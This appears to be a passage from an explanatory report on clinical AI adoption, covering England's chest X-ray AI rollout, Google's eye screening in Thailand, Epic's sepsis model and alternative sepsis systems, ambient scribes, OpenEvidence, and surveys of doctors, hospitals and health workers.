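| Second network | September 2024 | January 2025 |
| Third network | May 2024 | July to December 2024 |

The plan allowed about a month between signing a contract and using the tool, but these three networks took between two and nine months. Across the programme, 24 of the 66 trusts were using AI by November 2024 and 43 by June 2025. By July 2026 the number had reached 64, and AI supported one in three chest X-rays in England, according to Civil Service World's *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026).

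Choosing a tool was slow. Each network received between four and nine bids, and some evaluators didn't feel they knew enough about AI to tell the bids apart. Others complained of too much technical paperwork. Only two of the sixteen companies that bid won any contracts in the networks studied, and some of the losers alleged bias or threatened legal action. The networks couldn't sign contracts on behalf of their members, so in some networks every trust had to arrange its own.

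Each trust then had to repeat much of the work. Trusts had different imaging systems, so engineers connected the same tool several times. Trusts also had their own approval forms, which many refused to change, and some safety committees met infrequently. One network had already put all its trusts on the same imaging software and avoided most of the repetition. Another decided to standardise its software first, which delayed this tool but may make the next one easier to install.

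Trusts with a dedicated project manager found installing AI easier. Elsewhere, radiologists and IT staff managed the project on top of their usual jobs. In an interview about the later part of Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), the researchers said that some staff left their normal duties completely and that their inexperience sometimes delayed the launch. The recorded installation costs were modest for a radiology department, but the records had notable gaps. One trust lost its tool when the supplier went bankrupt.

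Hardly any of the delay was due to the tools' accuracy. *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the few staff who had used one by late 2024 found it easy. A tool can therefore take almost no effort to use but a great deal of work for the organisation to install, and the popular claim about healthcare covers only the effort of using it.

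### Faster reports, but no faster diagnosis

English radiologists had to finish their own reading before they looked at the AI's. This order guards against automation bias but leaves little chance to save reading time. The tool could still help by moving suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue.

A randomised trial in five trusts, *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, tested AI prioritisation on 93,326 X-rays requested by family doctors. The AI analysed X-rays every day but reordered the queue only on randomly chosen days. Prioritisation cut the median time to a radiologist's report from 47 hours to 34, according to Clinical Services Journal's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*. But the median wait for a CT scan was 53 days with or without it. Patients with lung cancer waited a median of 44 days for a diagnosis with prioritisation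 and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The 13 hours saved are about 1% of the time to diagnosis, and the hospitals hadn't changed any of the later steps. The trial therefore shows that a faster report helps little when patients are waiting for something else. It doesn't show whether AI helps radiologists notice cancers they would have missed, because the tool was available in both groups. The Nuffield Trust researchers found better results in trusts without a serious shortage of CT capacity, which fits this explanation. They also estimated that the programme lowered costs slightly and improved health by a negligible amount.

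The government is nonetheless spending another £20 million to put chest X-ray AI in every English trust by 2029. Its announcement, *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*, says that radiologists now analyse scans in an average of 4 days, compared with 8 days "for the most complex cases previously." These figures don't show that AI halved the wait, because one is an average and the other covers only the most complex cases. English hospitals are adopting a tool that is slow and awkward to install and has no large proven benefit to patients, mainly because central government is paying for it and wants them to have it.

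### Google's eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and early treatment prevents much of the harm. Thailand has millions of people with diabetes but only a few hundred retina specialists. Nurses in local clinics photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away, and patients could wait ten weeks for a result. Google had built a system that recognised the retinal damage about as well as a specialist and could give an answer within ten minutes.

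That is a speedup of about ten thousand times, far more than the tenfold rule requires. Emma Beede and colleagues at Google visited 11 clinics to see what happened when nurses began to use the system, and reported the results in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020).

The system rejected 21% of the 1,838 images that nurses submitted in the first six months because they weren't clear enough to grade safely. Good retinal photographs need a dark room, and only two of the clinics had a screening room they could darken. Nurses spent time retaking pictures and were frustrated when the system rejected an image in which they could see a healthy retina. Clinics also had to send the images over slow internet connections. At one clinic, the connection failed for two hours, and staff screened 100 patients that day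 instead of 200.

A rejected image also created work for the patient. Under the study's rules, anyone with an ungradable image was referred to a specialist at a hospital, which could mean a long journey and a day without pay. For this reason, some nurses discouraged patients from taking part. One nurse estimated that 40 to 50% of patients declined because they thought they would have to go to the hospital. Taking part also meant joining a research study, so some may have declined for other reasons.

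The researchers then changed the rule, but not the model, so that a specialist first looked at the rejected picture alongside the patient's records. A later study of nearly 8,000 patients at nine Thai sites (Ruamviboonsuk et al., *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2022) found that the system detected 91% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85% for the retina specialists who checked the images. In 2024 Google licensed the system to companies in Thailand and India, with the aim of providing six million free screenings over ten years. The system's large speed advantage made these problems worth solving but was not enough to solve them.

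### Epic's sepsis model

By contrast, Epic's sepsis model was already inside the EHR, so a hospital that used Epic could switch it on without a new supplier or data connection. Hundreds did, with little independent evidence about how well it worked. The news site STAT reported in 2021 that Epic had also offered hospitals financial rewards that depended partly on adopting its algorithms.

Andrew Wong and colleagues published the first large independent test that year, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They examined 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, and patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. The model's AUC was 0.63, but Epic had told hospitals to expect 0.76 to 0.83.

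At the alarm threshold the researchers studied, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. It found 843 of the sepsis cases and missed the other two thirds. Seven of every eight flagged patients didn't have sepsis. Most of those who did were already getting antibiotics promptly, and only 183 were not. Staff would therefore have had to review about 38 flagged patients to find each one whose treatment was late.

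Epic replied that the study had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. If so, installing the model properly took effort. But hospitals could switch it on without tuning it, which may be one reason it spread before anyone had published a good test.

A later Michigan study by Fahad Kamran and colleagues (2024) tested how much the model relied on doctors already suspecting sepsis. With scores from a patient's whole stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. The figure fell to 62% when the researchers used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 53%, barely better than chance, when they used only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection.

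Hospitals also needed to monitor AI tools after installing them. When COVID-19 arrived in spring 2020, sepsis alerts at 24 American hospitals rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Michigan switched its alerts off.

In 2022, Epic released a new version that no longer used antibiotic orders as an input, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own records before using it. Its AUC has been much better in later tests, including the 2026 comparison at NewYork-Presbyterian's hospitals, partly because of the extra work Epic asked of hospitals.

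### Sepsis systems built around the people who respond

The original model could help patients in the right setting. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial with 598 emergency patients flagged by the model. For half of them, the warning went to the emergency doctors and a pharmacist, who could speed up the antibiotics. These patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, and spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital. The trial was small, and emergency patients may be easier to help than the inpatients at Michigan, but the result is good evidence that how staff respond to a warning can matter as much as how good the warning is.

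Researchers at Johns Hopkins University designed another system, TREWS, with that response in mind. When TREWS flags possible sepsis, the clinician can open a page in the EHR that shows which measurements caused the alert, confirm or reject the diagnosis, and order treatment. In a study of five hospitals, Katharine Henry and colleagues (2022) found that clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts, a rate hospitals seldom report for any alert, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated.

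Roy Adams and colleagues (2022) compared deaths among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the TREWS alert system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill patients were, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the others. The comparison wasn't randomised, and clinicians may have confirmed alerts quickly when the signs were obvious or when the ward was quiet enough for them to give good care anyway. Some of the researchers had a financial interest in the company that sells TREWS.

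Duke's Sepsis Watch, which the hospital began using in 2018, shifts the work of watching for sepsis away from the busiest staff. Nurses from the rapid response team, who already dealt with deteriorating patients around the hospital, watch a list of high-risk patients on a tablet. When a patient looks worrying, a nurse checks the record and phones the emergency doctor, who doesn't have to open the tool.

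The system still depended on nurses' work. Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins interviewed the nurses for *Repairing Innovation* (2020). They had to learn when to call, how to word a warning to a doctor who hadn't asked for one, and how to explain a score that nobody could fully explain to them.

The three systems differed in accuracy as well as design, and their developers measured success differently, so comparing them can't show how much the design contributed. MetroHealth's trial is a better test of the design's effect because it kept the model the same and changed who received the warning.

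### What insurance claims count

Unlike hospitals' purchase announcements, insurance claims show how often hospitals billed for using an AI tool, though only a few tools have a billing code. Kevin Wu and colleagues (2023), the source of the AI device count that Jain and colleagues cite, searched American claims from 2018 to mid-2023. They found 67,306 claims for software that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan, and 15,097 for software that detects diabetic eye disease. Use was concentrated in richer, urban areas with an academic hospital.

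Unlike most of the others, the heart software can spare a patient an invasive test. The eye software lets a primary care clinic do something it couldn't do before. Neither case fully fits the tenfold rule or the friction view, since both tools need good images and some new routine, and both were reimbursed. The count predates the current wave of AI and the permanent billing code for plaque analysis.

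### How often doctors use their scribes

Ambient scribes mostly don't appear in claims, so the best evidence comes from software logs. They have spread unusually fast. About 60 were in use in the United States by 2025, according to a report that Kupferschmidt and colleagues cite. An analysis in *The American Journal of Managed Care* found that about six in ten American hospitals with Epic's EHR had adopted one by mid-2025. Kaiser Permanente has extended scribes to 40 hospitals in eight states, according to *the deployment has already happened*, an iccn newsletter for intensive care staff.

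The largest published logs come from Kaiser's doctors in Northern California. In the first ten weeks, 3,442 doctors tried an AI scribe, but only 968 used it in 100 or more visits (Tierney and colleagues, 2024). After 63 weeks, 7,260 doctors had used it in 2,576,627 visits, an average of 355 each, or fewer than six a week, although many doctors joined late and some work part time. The doctors' organisation estimated that the scribe had saved 15,791 hours of documentation, which works out to 22 seconds per visit.

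Smaller groups of volunteers use scribes more. In a Stanford pilot with 45 doctors, the scribe was on for 55% of visits, a rate between those in the UCLA and Wisconsin trials. A hospital can truthfully announce that thousands of doctors have adopted a scribe while most visits still happen without one. Doctors who find a scribe useful may still leave it off when a short follow-up needs only two lines of notes or a patient doesn't want a recording.

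Light use like this is consistent with Ercole's partial adoption, but a log can't confirm that because it doesn't record whether the clinic has changed its appointments or staffing.

### Building AI into the health record

Hospitals can skip much of the integration work when the EHR vendor supplies the AI. Providence, a large American health system, launched 12 of Epic's AI tools in April 2026 alone, according to the same intensive care newsletter. The English programme, by contrast, needed more than a year to get one tool into most of its trusts, though software that looks for cancer needs more checking than software that drafts text.

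Bruce (2026), in *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying*, reports that hospitals have dropped some AI tools because patients ignored them and others because Epic had made them redundant. The dropped products include a virtual navigator at Baptist Health and cameras at Renown Health that used AI to prevent falls. An adequate built-in tool may be enough to displace a separate product, because it spares the hospital a contract, a login and a connection to maintain. This fits the friction view, although the friction here affects purchasing decisions rather than how many clicks a doctor makes.

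In Qventus' survey *Beyond the Pilot* (2026), 74% of hospital leaders called dependence on their EHR vendor a top barrier to getting AI into use. Qventus sells AI to hospitals and has an interest in that answer, but the complaint is plausible because the EHR vendor controls the screen where every other tool has to appear. Outside companies can connect their tools when the vendor allows it. ChatGPT's version for healthcare gained a connection with Epic in 2026, though *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration* (Bruce, 2026) reports that leaders of five health systems, including Cedars-Sinai, trusted it only conditionally.

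### Does friction protect patients?

The Epic sepsis model is the best example of why hospitals should not remove every obstacle to installing AI. Hospitals installed it with almost no resistance, and patients and staff would have been better off if more hospitals had tested it first.

Hospitals still need to run local tests on tools that regulators have cleared. Jain and colleagues point out that regulators check whether a tool works, but not whether it fits a hospital's workflow or improves care enough to justify its cost. Developers had tested most FDA-cleared AI devices only on past data, and a study that Jain and colleagues cite found that almost half of authorised tools had no clinical validation. A local test may be the first check of a tool under the conditions in which staff will use it.

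The case against friction is that delay can also kill people. Suppose TREWS lowers the risk of death by 3.3 percentage points when clinicians confirm an alert promptly, and a hospital would have 500 patients a year whose alerts were confirmed promptly. About 16 more patients would then die for each year the hospital spent on approval. A weak tool does a different kind of harm. If staff at Michigan had spent five minutes on each of the 6,971 flagged stays, they would have lost about 580 hours in less than a year. They might also have felt falsely reassured about the patients the model missed, which is harder to count.

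The English programme shows that friction is different from testing, though both arguments treat them as the same. Nobody learned whether the AI found cancers from a dispute with a losing bidder or a wait for the next committee meeting. After all the delay, many trusts couldn't measure what the tool was doing once they had it, so their patients had waited longer without getting much protection in return. The researchers were surprised to find that the ability to monitor the tool hadn't been a factor in choosing which trusts to fund.

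Some trusts also ran the tool in "shadow mode", in which it analyses real scans but doesn't affect anyone's care. A few weeks of this can reveal a faulty connection or too many false alarms. Comparing the time of each alert with the time of the doctor's first order in shadow mode would probably have exposed the main weakness of Epic's first sepsis model. Hospitals could keep running checks like these themselves and share most of the others. If trusts accepted one another's security reviews and used the same forms, they could adopt good tools sooner without becoming less likely to detect bad ones.

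Britain seems to be moving in this direction. In September 2026 a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare recommended faster access to new tools with "proportionate safeguards", according to Latest Health News' *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). Proportionate safeguards ought to mean a lighter review for software that drafts a letter for a doctor to check than for software that decides an X-ray is normal.

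*The AI tools health systems still won't deploy* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in October 2026, technology leaders at Mass General Brigham, Reid Health and other health systems were still refusing to deploy certain uses of AI. Hospital leaders seem to be most wary of AI that acts alone. In a survey reported in *Hospitals hesitant to adopt fully autonomous AI* (Becker's Hospital Review), 62.5% of respondents named misinterpreted data as the top risk of AI without human oversight, and 75% relied on people to check AI output. All the published percentages are multiples of 12.5%, so the survey may have had as few as eight respondents.

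Hospitals that are cautious about autonomous AI and check every output give up the largest savings in labour. But a mistake by a tool that acts alone reaches the patient directly, and many hospitals can't yet monitor even the tools that only give advice. Reid Health has also become more careful about starting projects. Its chief information officer, Muhammad Siddiqui, says in Becker's Hospital Review's *AI regrets?* that it used to pursue interesting ideas before it had fully defined the problem. It now begins with the operational need and the result it wants, which at least gives it something to test the tool against.

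## What surveys of clinicians, hospitals and patients show

Most estimates of how common clinical AI is come from surveys, because software logs and insurance claims cover only a few tools at a few organisations. The best-known American figure comes from the American Medical Association (AMA), which announced in *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023.

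The AMA's full report, *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, gives a lower figure for use than the 81% in the press release. Between 15 January and 2 February 2026, 1,692 American physicians took part, and 1,342 of them answered the main question. That question listed 17 applications of AI and asked which, if any, they "currently incorporate" into their practice. Of those who answered, 72% chose at least one, 19% chose none, and 9% weren't sure which tools their practice offered. The AMA reached 81% by adding the unsure doctors to the users, and the full report labels this total "any awareness or use".

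The 2023 questionnaire had no option for unsure doctors, so the comparable figures, which leave them out, are 38% in 2023, 48% in 2024 and 72% in 2026. *2 in 3 physicians are using health AI* (Henry, 2025) gave the AMA's 2024 headline figure of 66%, which included 18% who were unsure. Leaving out unsure doctors makes the rise since 2024 24 points instead of 15, because their share halved. The AMA also added two applications to its list and began counting partly completed questionnaires, but neither change is likely to explain a rise that large. Participation was voluntary, so doctors interested in AI may have been more likely to answer.

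### Why research summaries spread faster than diagnosis

| Application | Doctors using it in 2024 | Doctors using it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Summaries of a patient's chart | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
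| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

In 2024, almost equal numbers of doctors used AI for research summaries and for help with diagnosis, but two years later more than twice as many used it for summaries as for diagnosis. The AMA also found a gap when it asked only doctors who considered an application relevant to their work. Of these, 70% expected to be using research summaries by the end of 2026, and 45% expected to be using AI for diagnosis. The gap may therefore not be fully explained by every doctor needing to keep up with research while many have little use for diagnostic software. Doctors also generally believed that AI could help with diagnosis, naming diagnostic ability as one of the areas where they expected the greatest benefit.

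Friction is a better explanation. A doctor can get a research summary from a free app, whereas a hospital has to buy and connect software that reads scans. A survey in Fierce Healthcare's *Most doctors are deep into AI adoption but dissatisfied with employers' approach* supports this. Doctors most often named documentation as a top use or priority for AI (65%), ahead of decision support (43%). Yet their most-used tool was OpenEvidence, a free medical search tool, at 45%, while the scribes Abridge and DAX Copilot had 5% and 2.4%. Doctors can sign up for OpenEvidence themselves, but they usually have to wait for an employer to buy a scribe.

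Risk and liability probably matter too. A wrong diagnosis can lead directly to the wrong treatment, while a doctor who reads a poor research summary still has to decide what to do. The AMA asked doctors to rank seven regulatory changes by how much they would increase trust and adoption, and clear rules on liability came first. But the AMA didn't ask about each application separately, so the ranking doesn't show whether fear of lawsuits holds back diagnostic tools in particular.

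The labels on the answer options may also explain part of the gap. A doctor who describes a patient's symptoms to a search tool and asks what might cause them could reasonably tick "summaries of medical research" instead of "assistive diagnosis".

### What "daily use" means

The AMA didn't ask how often doctors used AI at work, but several companies did, most of which have a commercial interest. Doximity, a professional network that sells AI tools to doctors, surveyed 3,151 of its physician members in two waves and reported that 54% used AI and 37% used it at least daily. The 54% is an average of 47% in April 2025 and 63% in January 2026, according to TechTarget. In Doximity's next survey, published in November 2026, more than half used AI daily, according to *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026).

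Other companies' figures are similar or higher. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing* reports that 52% of doctors use generative AI daily and 9% never use it. Yesil (2026), in *Primary Care Doctors Daily AI Usage Hits 75 Percent*, reports that daily AI use among primary care clinicians surveyed by Elation Health, an EHR vendor, rose from 45% in mid-2025 to 75% in late 2026.

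These companies benefit if AI use looks normal, and their respondents may be unusually comfortable with software. EMARKETER's *Frequency of AI Use in Clinical Practice Among US Physicians* (2026) warns that Doximity's earlier sample may not represent doctors in general. But Doximity's 63% was lower than the 72% the AMA found at about the same time, so the company's interest doesn't seem to have inflated that figure much. All the surveys also show that use is rising quickly.

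Daily use can still be light. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day and asks AI about one of them is a daily user, but uses it in only 5% of visits. If half of all doctors did this and the rest never used AI, AI would play a part in 2.5% of all visits. A survey that measures only daily use would give the same result if that half consulted AI about every patient.

### Training and electricity in Nigeria

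*Prepared or Unprepared?* (Rabiu, Zubair and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 761 health workers across Nigeria between December 2025 and March 2026, about a third of them physicians. Lack of training was the most commonly cited barrier to AI (84.7%), followed by poor infrastructure, such as power and equipment (71.1%), and cost (61.0%). About 61% cited fear of losing jobs and 53% cited data privacy. Staff resistance to change was the least cited of the ten barriers, at 38%.

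The researchers conclude that Nigeria lacks the conditions for using AI more than it lacks capable models. An unreliable power supply is a form of friction that better accuracy can't fix. But the ten barriers didn't include a lack of accuracy or usefulness in the tools, so the ranking can't show how much quality matters. Other answers in the same survey suggest that it does matter, because health workers who thought AI was more accurate scored higher on adoption. The correlation was 0.54, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

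Fear of being replaced by AI was almost unrelated to adoption scores (a correlation of −0.09), even though most respondents named job losses as a barrier. People can therefore name a barrier that has little to do with their own willingness to use AI.

The researchers recruited through professional networks and social media, and acknowledge that this probably attracted people who already knew about AI. The share who cited unreliable internet connections, 45.6%, may also be too low, because most people without a reliable connection would have missed the online questionnaire, and the paper copies went to people attending conferences and training events.

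### What hospitals report

Surveys of hospitals cover the stages before a clinician uses an AI tool. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) analysed a national survey of 2,174 hospitals from April to September 2024. About 52% had machine-learning models built into the EHR to predict outcomes such as a patient's deterioration. Among hospitals that used predictive models of any kind, 78% had some from their EHR vendor, 51% some from another company, and 48% had built some themselves.

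About 66% of these hospitals had tested most or all of their models for accuracy on their own patients. Only 53% had checked most of them for bias, and 53% kept monitoring most of them after installation. A third did none of the three for most of their models. The 66% may overstate how well hospitals test, because a hospital could test most of its models and still miss an important one, such as a sepsis alert. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the chief information officer usually fills in this survey. The person who reports the checks may therefore also be responsible for them.

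Generative AI spread faster than Everson and colleagues expected. In 2024, 31.5% of hospitals had it in their EHR, and the researchers predicted that half would by the end of 2025. In the 2025 survey, which Chen and Yan (2026) analyse in *Hospital market concentration and hospital adoption of artificial intelligence and machine learning*, 80.1% of hospitals used generative AI, inside or outside the EHR. The closest 2025 match to the earlier figure is about 70%, more than double the 2024 share.

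A hospital's choice of EHR seems to make a large difference to whether it uses generative AI. In 2024, 49% of hospitals with Epic's EHR used generative AI in it, compared with 16% of those with Oracle's. After adjusting for characteristics such as size and teaching status, Everson and colleagues found that Epic hospitals were 22 percentage points more likely to be using it or to plan to within a year. This fits the friction view, but hospitals that choose Epic may also differ in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

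Among hospitals that did only one of three kinds of check on their predictive models, 61% used generative AI, compared with 40% of those that did all three and 28% of those that did none. Thorough checking may slow hospitals down, but it can't be the main obstacle, because hospitals that did no checks used generative AI less than those that did all three. Some of the hospitals that did no checks may have lacked the staff either to check models or to use generative AI.

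### Tools doctors get for themselves

OpenEvidence spread without hospitals having to adopt it first. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes an analysis of OpenEvidence's records by Anupam Jena and colleagues, published in October 2026. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Jena contrasts this with the slow spread of electronic health records.

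Over those two and a half years, 950,000 American physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners asked 270 million questions, or about 284 each, which is roughly two a week. The current rate must be higher because most of them joined late. About 52% of the questions concerned clinical decisions, particularly treatment, and clinicians often asked about fields outside their specialty. The company told NBC News for *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool* that roughly 650,000 American doctors actively use it. That figure is hard to reconcile with the records unless very few of the monthly users are nurse practitioners or physician assistants, or the company counts active users differently.

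This is about as close to effortless adoption as medicine gets. According to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026), signing up requires the identification number the government gives licensed clinicians, and the main product is free because drug and device companies pay to advertise on it. Andreessen Horowitz, whose essay applied the tenfold rule to healthcare, is one of the investors.

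But OpenEvidence may also be ten times better than what it replaces. If a doctor would otherwise spend ten minutes searching through papers and gets an adequate answer in one, the tool is ten times faster. Its success therefore supports the popular claim without showing whether doctors adopted it because it was ten times better or because it was almost effortless to use.

The tool is easy to adopt partly because doctors can use it without work that a hospital would otherwise do. A search tool with no connection to the EHR has only the information the doctor types. A doctor who asks about an antibiotic and forgets to mention the patient's kidney disease may get a well-sourced answer that is wrong for that patient. Adding detail makes the answer more relevant but can expose private information. In the AMA survey, 71% of doctors were concerned about patients' privacy when using tools their institution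 didn't provide, compared with 42% for tools it did.

Accountability for these tools is also unclear. A hospital can't monitor mistakes made with an app it doesn't know its doctors are using. In *Daily AI Use Exposes Hospital Policy Deficit* (Yeşil, 2026), only 28% of doctors said their workplace had clear policies on AI, so many may not know whether their own use is allowed. That makes unapproved use hard to count in surveys, and doctors who know they are breaking a rule have a reason not to admit it.

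Independent testing has not kept up either. Researchers have mostly tested clinical AI tools on hypothetical or exam-style questions, according to Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. Their own evaluation used 620 questions that doctors in 30 specialties had asked OpenEvidence.

A survey that asks only whether doctors use a tool can miss their growing reliance on it. For example, Ben Long, a Mississippi doctor who describes himself as an AI sceptic, told The New York Times that he first used OpenEvidence to look up facts and now treats it as "a consultant, a thought partner".

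### Patients' own chatbots

Patients can ask a chatbot about their health without involving a doctor or hospital. In an AMA survey, about 30% of physicians believed that most of their patients were probably using AI this way, but only 8% said that most of their patients told them so, and 29% had never had a patient mention it. Physicians were guessing about their patients' behaviour, so the survey is better evidence of how little they know about patients' AI use than of how common it is.

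About 68% of doctors were happy for patients to ask AI about medications and side effects, but 46% would rarely or never want patients to use it to interpret a radiology report, and 49% said the same of pathology results. The AMA wrote in its summary that nearly half would "never" want this, but only about a quarter chose "never".

Patients may be most drawn to chatbots for uses that doctors dislike. A patient who receives a worrying scan report on a Friday evening can ask a chatbot at once or wait until Monday for the doctor. If the patient then brings the chatbot's diagnosis to the appointment, the doctor has to spend time checking it, so a tool that takes the patient almost no effort can create work for the clinic.

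### Where stated reasons and behaviour differ

In the AMA survey, 88% of doctors said it was important for a trusted body to validate an AI tool's safety and effectiveness, and 86% wanted assurances about data privacy. Many doctors evidently use tools without all of these assurances. They may mean what they say, but they could rate a factor as important without giving anything up, and a majority did so for 19 of the 21 factors listed. A survey that made them choose between a validated tool that takes two minutes and an unvalidated one that takes ten seconds would be more informative.

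Evidence of accuracy may also persuade doctors to adopt a tool without persuading them to follow its advice, as Agarwal's experiment with radiologists suggests.

Only 44% of doctors in the AMA survey said it mattered whether physicians they knew used a tool. But English bowel surgeons took up keyhole surgery sooner when more of their colleagues used it. Doctors may underestimate how much their colleagues influence them, or colleagues may matter more for an operation that surgeons learn from one another than for an app.

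Doctors also react to AI errors differently than Dietvorst's experiments on distrust after an error would predict. In the Doximity survey that Yeşil describes, three in four physicians had caught errors in AI output, yet more than half used AI every day. Doctors may tolerate the errors because they feel free to ignore or correct them.

The doctors who caught errors can't report the ones they missed. Clinicians surveyed by epocrates, which makes a medical reference app, stressed that they must check AI's output against primary sources. But the dermatology trial showed that a wrong answer can mislead doctors even when they can see its sources.

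The barriers people report in surveys fit the experiments better when they concern liability or training. The mock-jury studies give doctors reason to want clearer liability rules. Nigerian health workers' demand for training also fits what happened at Penda's clinics in Kenya. But clinicians there improved only after coaching followed their initial training, so a one-off course may not be enough.
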